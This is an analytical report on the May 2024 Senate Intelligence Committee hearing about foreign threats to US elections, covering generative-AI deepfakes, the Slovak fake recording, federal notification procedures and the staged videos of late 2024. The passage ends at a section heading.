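# The Senate Intelligence Committee hearing of 15 May 2024 on foreign election threats and generative AI

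## The hearing, the witnesses and the background

On 15 May 2024 the US Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, held a hearing on foreign threats to that November's elections. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, was the committee's vice chairman. Three officials testified: Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence; Jen Easterly, who headed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and Larissa Knapp, who ran the National Security Branch of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Senators wanted to know what Russia, China and Iran were doing to sway American voters, and how much generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) would help them.

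The hearing ran from 2:37 to 4:20 p.m., according to the official transcript, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2025). Twelve senators attended and eight asked questions. It was the committee's first open hearing of the campaign season, and the public setting limited what the witnesses could say. When John Cornyn of Texas asked how many migrants had ties to Islamic State operatives, Haines offered to say more only in a closed session. The agencies may therefore have known more than they said in their testimony.

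Haines and Easterly each made an opening statement. Knapp did not, and she spoke briefly and seldom during the questioning, so readers need her written statement for the FBI's view. *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (Knapp, 2024) describes the threat and the bureau's preparations in full.

### What the three agencies did

State and local officials run American elections. The federal agencies that testified each handled a different part of supporting those officials.

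Haines's office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), coordinates the agencies of the US intelligence community. Haines (2024) explained in her written statement that ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center organised the election work. An official there, the Election Threats Executive, coordinated what the agencies collected and analysed. ODNI also ran the notification framework, the interagency procedure for deciding whether to tell targets, companies or the public about a foreign influence operation. Most notifications stayed private.

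CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helped states and counties protect their election systems. It took on this work in 2017, when the federal government designated election systems as critical infrastructure. Its services were free and voluntary. In her written statement, *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections*, Easterly (2024) lists scans for weaknesses in internet-facing systems, inspections of buildings, training and rehearsals. CISA also paid part of the cost of an information-sharing centre that gave election offices warnings and security tools. All 50 states and more than 3,700 local jurisdictions belonged to the centre.

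The FBI investigated crimes and foreign intelligence operations. Knapp said each of its 56 field offices had two election crimes coordinators, along with other contacts for cyber and counterintelligence threats. She told the senators that when the bureau had evidence that a foreign actor was behind an online account, it gave social media companies the information it had, sometimes only an email address or a phone number, and left them to act on it.

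Haines, Easterly and Knapp described the offices as they were in May 2024, and some of this support has since ended. In a June 2026 letter, published in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Padilla, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations* (2026), three Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration had stopped funding the information-sharing centre. They also said that CISA had no plan for fielding election security advisors, although Congress had provided the money.

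### Influence, interference and attribution

Rubio opened by distinguishing election interference from election influence. He described interference as an attack on election systems, such as hacking a voter database or tampering with the system a state uses to report its early, unofficial results. Influence covers covert or deceptive attempts to change what voters think or whether they vote. Rubio placed it in the long history of wartime propaganda, which he thought could now spread faster and more convincingly. He considered influence a much harder problem than interference. Protecting computers is difficult, he said at the close, but it is technical work that red and blue states need equally. A warning about a message that helps one candidate, however, is bound to look partisan to somebody.

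Warner used the terms differently, speaking of two forms of "election interference", one of which was influence. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Assessment on Foreign Threats to the 2020 U.S. Federal Elections* (2021) had used a third definition, treating interference as the subset of influence aimed at the technical side of an election, such as registration or the counting of ballots. Rubio's narrow sense is more useful here because the evidence for interference differs so much from the evidence for influence. An auditor can check a machine's count against paper ballots, but no one has a comparable way to check why people voted as they did.

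Generative AI came up at the hearing mostly in connection with influence, especially deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Intelligence officials distinguish showing that a recording is a deepfake from attribution, which means establishing who made it or who is behind the accounts that spread it. Knapp described attribution as slow but possible. Investigators trace the origin, gather the available intelligence, serve legal process on companies that hold records, and repeat these steps using what they have learned.

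### The precedents of 2016 and 2020

Earlier Russian interference shaped the senators' fears. In 2016 Russia ran a digital and disinformation campaign that the intelligence community eventually judged to be an attempt to tilt the presidential race towards Donald Trump, according to The Record's *Officials defend election security efforts* (2024). Warner's examples came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts. He said its imitations of the Tennessee Republican Party and of Black Lives Matter had more followers than the real organisations. Russian operators also brought opposing crowds to the same place in Houston at the same time, and Warner credited the police with preventing violence.

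In 2020 Iran targeted tens of thousands of Democratic voters with emails, supposedly from the far-right group the Proud Boys, that warned them to vote for Trump. The federal government exposed the operation before election day in a joint announcement that Warner and Haines both held up as a model. Prosecutors charged two Iranians the following year, and the Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged for Cyber-Enabled Disinformation and Threat Campaign* describes a scheme to intimidate voters and undermine their confidence. Bloomberg reported that, according to the indictment, the men had also hacked confidential voter information from at least one state election website. The case therefore involves both kinds of interference that Rubio distinguished, hacking an election website and sending voters threatening messages, and like the Russian campaign, the Iranian one did not need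 generative AI.

Since 2016 the committee had held open and closed hearings before every federal election, with officials, social media executives and independent researchers as witnesses. The May hearing was part of that series, and on 18 September the committee heard from the technology companies, in a hearing that Tiber Creek Group summarised in *Senate Intelligence Committee Hearing on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections*. Access to officials has since been less dependable. The three senators who wrote in June 2026 complained that the FBI and CISA had not met requests for briefings on the coming midterms, which they called a departure from previous years. By October, Warner was reporting better access under a new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

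### Why Warner expected worse in 2024

Warner gave four reasons for thinking that foreign efforts could be more sophisticated and aggressive than before.

He began with motive, saying that American elections now bore directly on wars in which foreign governments had a stake. For Vladimir Putin, influencing US opinion was "a cheap way to erode American and Western support for Ukraine". The war between Israel and Hamas, he added, had given rise to much disinformation since October 2023.

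His second reason was AI. Warner said that manipulating audio and video had still been a challenge four years earlier, but that AI tools now made it possible at unprecedented speed and scale. He cited a fake video of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the scientist who became the face of the government's Covid-19 response, and fake audio of President Biden that gave New Hampshire voters false advice about when to vote. Congress had passed no new safeguards in the previous 18 months. A Senate committee had approved some bipartisan bills that same day, but Warner doubted that they would produce a national law on deepfakes, and pointed instead to the dozen or more states that had acted alone.

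The third reason was that growing numbers of Americans, across the political spectrum, distrusted federal agencies, the police and the mainstream press, and relied on conspiracy theories they found online. That makes a false story easier to plant and, as Rubio also worried, an official denial less useful.

Finally, Warner pointed to weaker cooperation between the government and social media platforms. He blamed a litigation campaign, under way since 2022, against the voluntary sharing of threat information with the companies. A January 2024 release from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2024) describes a brief he had filed urging the reversal of an appeals court decision that, in his view, would stop such sharing. He also accused some platforms of spending less on the problem or losing interest in it, and he cited the rise of TikTok, whose Chinese ownership worried both him and Rubio.

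Only one of the four reasons is about AI. The others concern the attackers' motives, the public's mood and the state of the defences, and any of them could have made 2024 worse even if AI had not improved. A rise in foreign activity that year would therefore not by itself show that AI had caused it.

### "Never been better prepared"

The witnesses were more confident. Haines conceded that the threat was growing more complicated, but said the government had "never been better prepared to address the challenge". Easterly told the committee that election infrastructure had never been more secure. Knapp wrote that the FBI "remains ahead of these threats", although she thought it was too early in the election cycle to see their full impact.

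Easterly offered the most evidence. Since the start of 2023, CISA had carried out more than 340 cybersecurity assessments and 520 physical ones, and had trained over 9,000 people. These figures measure the agency's activity, not its effectiveness. Her better arguments were about the design of the election system. She said the machines that record and count votes were not connected to the internet; only voter registration and election-night reporting were. States and counties use different equipment and procedures, so no single attack could reach them all. In the close contests of 2020, officials had paper records to recount and audit. She knew of no evidence that anyone had altered votes in 2018, 2020 or 2022.

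These measures address interference, but Warner's four reasons were mainly about influence, which paper ballots can't counter. Easterly also met some doubt about CISA's work against interference. Angus King, an independent from Maine, had heard from election officials who felt that CISA was not giving them enough support, and Warner had heard of counties dropping the agency's network sensors. Easterly replied that fewer than five of the 1,083 sensors across the country had not been renewed.

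Haines made the broader claim but gave less support for it. Her statement described offices, procedures and technical tools, most of them plainly useful, but gave no measure for comparing 2024 with 2020. Warner had made that comparison in March and reached the opposite conclusion. The Washington Times (2024) reported him telling a summit that the country's cyber posture had worsened, in part because information-sharing with the platforms had slowed dramatically. A government can be better organised than before and still face a harder task, so three of Warner's four points are compatible with Haines's claim. The fourth, the slowdown in information-sharing, conflicts with it at least in part, because cooperation with the platforms is part of preparedness. Knapp's assurance that the FBI passed on what it found shows that sharing continued in some form, but she did not say how much was shared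 or what the companies did with it.

A good part of the hearing had little to do with AI. Easterly said threats against election workers were perhaps more concerning than foreign influence, and Ron Wyden of Oregon raised the use of foreign money to compromise candidates. James Lankford of Oklahoma complained that states had left federal election grants unspent for years, including Louisiana, which had used none of its $14.5 million.

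### Using the record

The transcript, printed by the Government Publishing Office in 2025, is the only full official record of the questions and answers, but it contains a wrong date. The title page correctly gives 15 May 2024, while the first page of the proceedings is headed "Tuesday, February 23, 2024", a day that was a Friday. The hearing page of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) and the government's catalogue entry for the U.S. Senate's *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2024) both give 15 May.

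The transcript is more seriously misleading in Haines's central sentence on AI, where she credits the technology with "reducing the number of relatively sophisticated influence operations". Her written statement has "cost" in place of "number", which means that the operations are getting cheaper, not fewer. The error seems to be Haines's rather than the transcriber's, since ODNI's own text of the speech, *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI* (2024), prints "number" followed by "cost" in square brackets.

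The sources also differ on Easterly's opening statement. In the transcript, she says generative AI "will" exacerbate foreign efforts to undermine confidence in elections, but CISA's published version, *Opening Statement by CISA Director Jen Easterly*, has "could". Roll Call's *Government officials warn of complex threats to US elections* (2024) also quoted "will", which suggests that she said it, but the milder word may be closer to the agency's considered view. Knapp gave two accounts of the prosecutions for threats to election workers. She told Wyden there had been 17 convictions and 13 sentencings, then told Lankford that 17 cases had been charged, with 13 convictions. Her written statement supports the second account.

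The written statements are the safer source for anything the witnesses prepared in advance, and quotations from the transcript are worth checking against them. The statements can also contain errors. The cover of Knapp's, for example, addresses it to the "Select Commerce on Intelligence" instead of the Select Committee.

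## What the witnesses said about generative AI and about Russia, China and Iran

Most of the testimony about AI, and nearly all of the testimony about foreign governments, consisted of intelligence judgments, which are conclusions analysts draw from material the public cannot inspect. Haines named no sources and seldom said how sure the agencies were. Outsiders can still partly test such judgments by working out exactly what each one means and checking the examples. Haines gave only one worked example of AI in an election, a fake recording from Slovakia, but journalists and researchers have published enough about it for outsiders to check her account closely.

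### Haines's three trends

Haines said three trends had made the threat more diverse and complex over the past several years. More foreign actors, including non-state ones, wanted to influence elections. More commercial firms were available for governments to hire for this work. New technology, "particularly generative AI and big data analytics", was adding to the threat.

Cuba is one example of the growing number of actors. Rubio, drawing on a US assessment of the 2022 midterms, said Cuba had tried to damage particular Florida candidates it saw as hostile, and he suspected he was one of them. Warner listed others that had at least considered meddling since 2016, including Venezuela, Hezbollah and cybercriminals seeking profit. Haines added that some countries gave money to candidates they liked and tried to hide it, a tactic that doesn't require AI.

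Late in the hearing, Warner cited reports by Mandiant and Graphika, two companies that investigate online threats, that foreign governments had hired unwitting people through the freelance sites Fiverr and Freelancer. Somebody had also used Cameo, a site that sells personal video messages from celebrities, to obtain clips for anti-Ukraine messaging. Haines replied that marketing, public relations and reputation management firms did such work too, some of them knowingly. Governments liked these firms because they were nimbler than intelligence services, were often better at running campaigns, and hid the client. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee transcript, the agencies judged in 2020 that such firms had helped manipulate information in at least 48 countries.

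That figure counts countries, not operations or elections, and Haines did not say whether the United States was among them. She used it to illustrate a practice that was "becoming increasingly widespread", but a count for one year cannot show growth. It does show that the trade was well established two years before the release of ChatGPT. Hired firms and generative AI can both supply a government with fluent local content and help conceal its involvement, so a rise in foreign activity could come from either.

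### The claims about AI

Haines said that AI enables more actors to run targeted campaigns. A small group that could never afford writers, translators and video editors can now get passable work from software. She said AI also lowers the cost of fairly sophisticated operations, which helps large governments too, since the same budget pays for more. She added that AI makes attribution harder. She did not explain how, but fluent text lacks the clumsy phrasing that can give a foreign author away, and there are more possible suspects when more actors can run campaigns. She said foreign actors were already using AI to produce authentic-looking messages more efficiently and at greater scale, adapted to different languages and cultures.

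This testimony is about making messages and hiding their origin. Haines did not claim that AI made the messages more persuasive or changed how anyone voted. She also grouped generative AI with big data analytics, the use of large datasets to find and sort audiences, so some of the improvement in targeting may come from better data. She told Wyden that Russia and China both sought polling data to help choose targets.

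The FBI's Knapp (2024) wrote in *Statement of Larissa L. Knapp* that generative AI "has lowered the threshold" for creating fake accounts and media that can amplify false narratives. She wrote that it gives less sophisticated adversaries abilities they lacked and gives sophisticated ones scale and efficiency. The fake accounts are important because they can be used to spread a message as well as make one. Haines made no comparable point in her opening statement about how AI might help a message reach people.

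Easterly made the most modest claim, that generative AI would exacerbate existing foreign efforts. She said this only in her spoken remarks. In her written statement, she discussed generative AI as a subject for training and guidance, including a January 2024 guide for election officials on how malicious actors use it.

The three officials agreed on the direction of change, but none quantified it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Easterly's written account of the foreign threat relies on ODNI's annual assessment and the FBI belongs to the intelligence community that Haines coordinated.

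### Russia, China and Iran

Haines called Russia "the most active foreign threat to our elections". She said its influence operations tended to aim at eroding trust in American institutions, worsening social and political divisions, and reducing Western support for Ukraine. It ran them through its intelligence services, hackers, state media, proxies and social media trolls. Answering Warner, she said Russia also tried to incite disorder around elections in other countries, sometimes to distract the police from managing the vote. Michael Bennet of Colorado raised Doppelganger, a Kremlin-backed operation that imitated the websites of real newspapers. Haines replied that exposure and the withdrawal of broadcasting licences were making some of Russia's outlets harder to use.

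China wanted support for its policies and wanted American democracy to look chaotic, ineffective and unrepresentative. Haines said China was growing more confident that it could influence elections around the world but still feared the consequences of being caught. The agencies had judged that it did not try to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election, mainly because of that fear. Haines said she had "no information to suggest" that it would take a more active part in the 2024 presidential race, although it continued to promote politicians at all levels who took positions it favoured.

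Haines said Iran was becoming "increasingly aggressive" in seeking to stoke discord and undermine confidence in democratic institutions, using threats as well as disinformation. She expected it to keep using its intelligence services and Iran-based online influencers. Rubio added that, according to the assessment of the 2022 midterms, Iranian officials had advocated using covert social media accounts to set American extremist groups against one another, more likely in 2024 than in 2022.

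In her opening statement, Haines explicitly linked generative AI to only one of the three countries, China. When Lankford asked what China was doing to influence American public opinion, she said its tactics included funding candidates it preferred, using deepfake technology to generate content, and collecting polling data to choose targets. She said the Chinese military also took over social media accounts and used them to spread disinformation. But she was describing China's tactics "globally", and she mentioned elections in Taiwan, Australia and Canada as well as American congressional candidates. She did not say that China had aimed a deepfake at American voters.

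Haines linked AI most clearly to the country she thought least likely to try to sway the presidential race. She did not name Russia, the most active of the three, as using AI, but it may well have been, since she said that "foreign influence actors" in general had benefited from it. Her testimony is not enough to rank the three countries by their use of AI, or to conclude that the most active relied on it most.

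### Deepfakes that China and Iran did not release

On the day of the hearing, CNN reported that Chinese and Iranian operatives had each prepared deepfake audio or video for the closing weeks of the 2020 campaign but never released it. Its sources were unnamed current and former US officials, one of whom said that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had collected the intelligence. The sources did not know what the deepfakes depicted or why the operatives held them back, and they cited no evidence that the two countries had worked together.

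If the report is right, foreign interest in election deepfakes predates the tools that worried the senators in 2024. The report also fits Haines's statement that China did not deploy efforts to change the 2020 result, because preparing an operation is different from deploying it. Some officials who saw the intelligence at the time were unimpressed. A former senior official told CNN that the technology had probably not been good enough, and that such an operation also required an appetite for risk, which Iran probably had and China did not. Generative AI has removed much of the technical difficulty, but it does not by itself make a government more willing to take risks. In 2024 Haines ascribed to China the same fear of exposure that she said had restrained it in 2020.

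The former official also doubted that China understood which issues divided Americans or how to exploit them, something Russia did much better. This complicates Haines's point about adapting content to other cultures. Software can turn a Chinese slogan into idiomatic English, but choosing a subject that will anger voters in Wisconsin requires some knowledge of the state, and an operator without it may not notice when the software gets it wrong.

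### The Slovak recording

Haines gave an example from Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. She said that two days before the vote, someone released a fake audio recording in which a candidate seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election. Others quickly showed that it was fake and had signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary in the 48 hours before polls open, so news organisations and the government struggled to expose it. Haines said the victim "ended up losing in a very close election".

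The candidate was Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist was Monika Tódová of the newspaper Denník N. Šimečka's party came second with 17.96 per cent of the vote, according to the official results in TASR's *Smer-SD Official Winner of General Election, State Commission Confirms*. Smer-SD, the party of Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.94 per cent and took 42 of the 150 seats in parliament, against 32 for Progressive Slovakia. Its lead was 147,881 votes (681,017 to 533,136), according to the Robert Schuman Foundation. A lead of about five percentage points is hard to call very close. Haines (2024) wrote only "close" in her statement, and she seems to have added the "very" as she spoke.

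Her account of the exposure is partly right. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed the day hour by hour. The recording, set to a still picture with subtitles, appeared on a public Telegram channel at 12:05 p.m. on 28 September, about two hours after someone created the file. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at around 3 p.m. The police warned about AI fakes within roughly an hour of his post, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published a rebuttal shortly before 10 p.m. Facebook labelled the video as false the same day. So the authorities and fact-checkers exposed the fake fairly quickly, during the restricted period. Spreading the correction as widely as the recording was harder while the press could not freely discuss the election and copies were circulating on Telegram and in chain emails.

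Nobody has established who made the recording. It first became widely visible on a Telegram channel run by Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and Supreme Court head with pro-Kremlin views. He had forwarded it from a hidden private account, and it has not been traced further. On the same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure a victory for Progressive Slovakia. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats saw similarities between the accusation and the recording, but said his office could not prove a connection. In *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023, updated March 2024), Women Press Freedom welcomed a Slovak prosecutor's decision to investigate.

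The author could plausibly have been Slovak. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, a Slovak outlet with ties to the far-right Republic party had already released a fake recording of the president, Zuzana Čaputová, endorsing one of the party's candidates. Five days before the election, the party itself, which went on to win 4.75 per cent of the vote and no seats, released two videos with cloned voices of Čaputová and Šimečka.

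Haines accurately presented the recording as a case of generative AI in an election abroad, and she did not attribute it to any foreign state. But she mentioned it at a hearing on foreign threats, immediately after a sentence about foreign influence actors, and Warner had earlier cited Slovakia as a target of Russian operations. A listener could easily have taken the recording as proof that Russia had used a deepfake against Slovakia, a neighbour of Ukraine, but neither Haines nor the Slovak authorities had shown this.

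Opinions differ on whether the recording changed the result. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) asserted that the video "swung" the election. Šimečka's party had led in the exit polls, which made its defeat look like a sudden reversal. But *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) pointed out that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his vote. The paper found it reductive to call this the first election swung by deepfakes. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the election, only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. On this account, the recording repeated what many voters already thought.

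The recording is also unlikely to have decided the election. To put Smer-SD ahead, it would have had to change nearly 148,000 decisions by keeping Šimečka's supporters at home or bringing out new Fico voters, or about 74,000 by moving people directly from one party to the other. AFP's fact-checker counted more than 100,000 views, some presumably repeat views or views by voters who already disliked Šimečka. But the count leaves out emails and private messages, so the true audience may have been much larger.

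Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, doubted that the fakes had cost the party votes. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he said the party's own analysis suggested it had done better than Smer-SD among people who decided in the last days. His doubt deserves some weight because a losing party has a reason to blame a fake, though an internal analysis is weak evidence. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* reaches the opposite conclusion, giving such misinformation a key role in rousing disenchanted voters, but it describes its analysis as speculative because of a lack of data.

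De Nadal and Jančárik did not conclude that the recording was harmless, noting that researchers have trouble measuring what circulates in private messaging and that well-known politicians had lent the recording their authority by passing it on. The case is good evidence that someone could cheaply produce a plausible fake and release it at an awkward moment, but not that such a fake can decide an election. Haines never quite said that it could, though her last sentence about the case suggested it.

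### Cornyn's objection

John Cornyn questioned whether AI deserved so much attention. He said campaigns had never been "exemplars of truth telling", and he did not think it made "a whole lot of difference" whether a computer or a human being produced a false message. He counted among the human sources the 51 former intelligence officials who in 2020 had wrongly cast suspicion on Russia over the contents of Hunter Biden's laptop. No witness responded to his point about AI, and he moved on to the security of voting systems.

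Haines and Knapp's earlier testimony implies an answer. Cornyn was comparing one lie with another, and he has a point that a voter misled by a false story is equally misled whoever wrote it. Haines and Knapp were talking about quantity. If AI makes lies cheaper to produce, more people can spread them, in more languages and versions, and investigators have more to trace before election day. A deepfake can also be more convincing than a written rumour, because many people treat a recording of a candidate's voice as proof. That difference is one of degree, as De Nadal and Jančárik would insist, since recordings have always needed someone to interpret and vouch for them.

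In CNN's story that day, Lee Foster, a specialist in tracking influence operations, identified a weakness in the argument from quantity. He said foreign operators had rarely struggled to create content. Their main difficulty was getting it in front of enough of the right people, and AI had not yet solved that. He accepted that AI made operators more efficient but saw no evidence that it made their campaigns more effective. Knapp's point about fake accounts partly answers this, although a new account with no followers does not reach many voters. Cheaper production answers Cornyn only if cost had been holding foreign governments back, and none of the three witnesses said that it had.

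## Who would tell voters that a video is fake

Marco Rubio asked the witnesses to imagine a convincing fake video, released 72 hours before election day, of a candidate for Congress making a racist remark or doing something horrifying. He asked who would tell voters it was fake, and how that person could avoid seeming to help the candidate. When a hurricane approaches, he said, the National Hurricane Center puts meteorologists on television, and both Republicans and Democrats act on the forecast. He knew of no equivalent for an election.

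### The White House exercise

Rubio based his questions on *Biden officials confront limits of federal response*, a February 2024 CNN report by Lyngaas. It describes a December 2023 exercise in the White House Situation Room, based on accounts from four people familiar with it. In the scenario, Chinese operatives had made an AI-generated video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots, and the second-ranking officials of the FBI, the CIA and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security had to respond. They spent nearly an hour on it, partly because they could not be sure that China was responsible. Nobody volunteered their own agency to tell the public, and the group preferred to let state election officials lead.

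Rubio gave Haines a starker version, in which the officials established that the video was fake and then no one knew what happened next. Haines had not attended, but she said she understood that this was "not actually an accurate representation" of the discussion. She did not say what was wrong with it. Rubio's summary may explain part of the disagreement, since according to Lyngaas the officials did decide to leave public comment to the states.

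That decision didn't satisfy Rubio either. He said a state official could only repeat that somebody in Washington had called the video fake. The states were also unevenly prepared. CNN had asked election officials in all 50 states about deepfakes, and of the 33 that replied, fewer than half mentioned training, policies or programmes designed to deal with deepfakes.

### The procedure Haines described

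Haines told Rubio that a process did exist. Readers can work out the order of its steps from her answers and opening statement in the Senate Intelligence Committee transcript.

It starts with detection. The agencies may learn of a fake through intelligence, or someone else may notice it online.

Specialists then have to work out whether the recording is genuine. Haines said the intelligence community had a group for this, which used software from the Semantic Forensics programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme's tools look for details that don't make sense together, such as mismatched earrings, and for statistical traces left by editing. State and local officials could ask for the same help through the FBI, but only if they suspected that a recording was synthetic or manipulated and it also broke a law or had a link to a foreign actor.

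If intelligence points to a foreign operation, the case goes to the notification framework. Under the policy behind it, which dates from after the 2016 election, officials are to set aside partisan considerations and judge whether publicity would weaken the operation or merely spread its message. Haines said the group could reach an expedited decision within 48 hours and was trying to shorten that. In Rubio's scenario, a decision that took the full 48 hours would leave voters one day to hear the warning, and many would already have voted. Voters would have less time if the 48 hours began only after the video was authenticated, a point Haines did not address.

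The last step is to choose who makes the announcement, and officials would use the framework for that too. Haines said she could do it herself, but that a state or local official was sometimes better placed to go first, with federal agencies "to come back behind". Her answer closely resembles the decision officials reportedly reached in the December exercise.

Attribution can delay the whole process. John Cornyn asked Knapp whether investigators could identify a culprit before an election deadline, and she said it would depend on how easy the case was and what intelligence they had. As Rubio pointed out, experts can show that a video is fake without knowing who made it. But the framework covers foreign operations, and officials told Lyngaas that they were more reluctant to speak when an American might be involved, because they feared seeming to sway the election or restrict speech. A quick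 federal warning was therefore least certain when a fake's origin was unknown.

### What Rubio, King and Risch wanted

Rubio wanted one official, named in advance, who would promptly say that a video was fake even if nobody could tell who made it. He admitted that this would not solve the problem of trust. If the intelligence director declared a damaging video of Biden to be fake, he said, Trump's supporters would suspect her of helping Biden, and Biden's supporters would suspect the reverse if the video were of Trump.

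Angus King of Maine wanted the government to disclose the sources of political messages, but not to become the "truth police" by sorting true claims from false ones. If the agencies knew that a message came from abroad, he thought they should say so immediately, whether or not it was true, and let voters judge it. He said that nobody may speak at a Maine town meeting with a bag over their head. He feared that the notification framework was a "bureaucratic nightmare" that might not produce a warning about a November election until February.

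Under King's rule, officials don't have to judge whether content is true, but the rule doesn't cover a fake whose maker they can't identify. Rubio saw another difficulty. Foreign operators often amplify opinions that Americans already hold, so announcing that Russia is spreading a view can make Americans who sincerely hold it look like Russian agents. Adam Hickey, a former Justice Department official, told Lyngaas that naming a foreign government at least lets voters weigh a message by its source, but that officials who call something fake without nearly indisputable proof will be accused of meddling.

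James Risch of Idaho asked about domestic falsehoods, such as the letter about Hunter Biden's laptop that Cornyn also cited. In October 2020, its 51 signatories wrote that their experience made them deeply suspicious of Russian involvement, but their suspicion turned out to be wrong. Risch asked whether Haines would go on camera to correct former officials if she knew they were wrong. She said that this was not her responsibility and that she was not the best "arbiter of what is true and false". Warner thought such a case might be the FBI's responsibility.

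Rubio said the letter mattered because it had led social media companies to block the story, but Twitter and Facebook restricted the story on 14 October, five days before the letter appeared. The signatories also wrote that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Rubio had a stronger case when he said the episode had convinced part of the country that intelligence agencies interfere in elections, even though the signatories had left government. Any later warning would have to overcome that belief.

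Haines defended choosing the speaker case by case, because the best person to rebut a fake depends on what it shows. For example, a county clerk can recognise a counterfeit ballot, and a candidate knows what he said. The weakness of this approach is that officials must choose the speaker while the fake is spreading. Warner was friendlier to Haines than Rubio was, but he also ended the hearing by asking for a "pre-assigned process" for the final month before the election.

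### Examples cited at the hearing

Warner's model for such a warning was the 2020 announcement about Iran's threatening emails, which he remembered as a show of force by the heads of several agencies. It came on 21 October, about a day after voters began reporting the emails. It should have been harder to dismiss as partisan, because a Republican administration was warning about emails whose senders posed as Trump supporters. But Democrats objected when John Ratcliffe, then the intelligence director, said the emails were meant to damage Trump.

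Easterly cited a case from New Hampshire, where voters received automated calls in a cloned version of Biden's voice two days before the January 2024 presidential primary. John Formella, the state's attorney general, announced that the calls were probably criminal and that people should ignore them, and David Scanlan, the secretary of state, repeated the message across the media. Turnout was higher than Scanlan had expected, which is reassuring but doesn't show how many people the calls kept at home. The calls were also a domestic operation, so the case offers little evidence about the federal procedure. And they contained advice about voting, a subject on which state officials have obvious authority. Those officials would have less to contribute if a recording appeared to show a candidate insulting a constituent.

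She also praised Arizona, where the secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, had been using deepfakes of himself to train local officials in exercises set on the day before an election. He invited local media to take part. The exercises prepared the people most likely to speak first about a fake video, but could not test whether the public would believe those people.

Haines gave an example from the day of the hearing. A press report had described a video in which a supposed whistleblower claimed to have worked in Ukraine for a CIA-backed "troll farm" interfering in the American election. Haines attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russian-affiliated group that makes and spreads fake videos. The CIA denied the story immediately after the press report, and Haines told the committee that it was "patently false". She did not say when the video had first appeared, so it is unknown how long voters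 waited for a denial. The case was also easy because the CIA knew firsthand whether the claim was true and could rebut it without defending a candidate.

### The fakes of October and November 2024

Harder tests came in the last weeks of the campaign. In mid-October a video spread on X in which a man accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of abusing him as a student. Roughly five or six days later, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) attributed fabricated claims of illegal conduct in Walz's earlier career to Russian influence actors. ODNI cited "several indicators of manipulation" in the material but did not say whether AI had produced it.

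On 24 October another video appeared to show a person in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. The county's board of elections called it fake within hours, after seeing that the envelopes and ballots were not its own. ODNI, the FBI and CISA blamed Russia in a joint statement the next day. On 31 October a man in a third video said that he was a Haitian immigrant who had voted several times in Georgia. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, denounced it that day, and the three agencies attributed it to Russia on 1 November. Both videos appear to have been staged with people on camera, not generated by AI.

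The agencies issued one more joint statement on 4 November, the eve of the election. It concerned a fake interview about ballot fraud in Arizona, which Fontes's office had already refuted. The agencies called the video recent but gave no date, so it is unclear how long they took to respond. They did not say that AI had made it.

In Pennsylvania and Georgia the procedure worked much as Haines had said it would. A local official spoke first, the federal agencies followed, and the attribution took about a day, half the time she had promised. The Bucks County video was staged, so software for detecting synthetic images would have found little in it. The election office could tell it was fake because it knew what its own stationery looked like.

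The Walz video was closest to Rubio's scenario because it attacked a candidate's character and no election office could check the claim against its records. The federal warning about it also took the longest. At that speed, a warning about a video released 72 hours before the vote would have come after the polls closed.

### The companies

Social media and AI companies could in principle act sooner than any government. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, a group of them signed the Tech Accord, a pledge to counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to work on marking AI-made content, detecting fakes and educating voters. Three months later Warner asked the witnesses, "where's the beef?" He saw no common watermarking standard emerging. Easterly replied that AI companies were directing users' election questions to official sites, and Haines said the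 companies were still building up their capacity.

The day before the hearing, Warner wrote to all 26 signatories to ask what each company had done about labels, detection tools and complaints from people it had allowed others to impersonate (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments*, 2024). He wrote again in March 2026, this time to 17 companies, to request rapid-response channels where news organisations could have suspect media checked, and a public database of fakes that platforms had removed (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). He called the companies' voluntary efforts and a patchwork of state laws "some of the only meaningful interventions" available, and said "an abrupt pullback in federal resources" had made the need greater.

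### What happened to the federal offices

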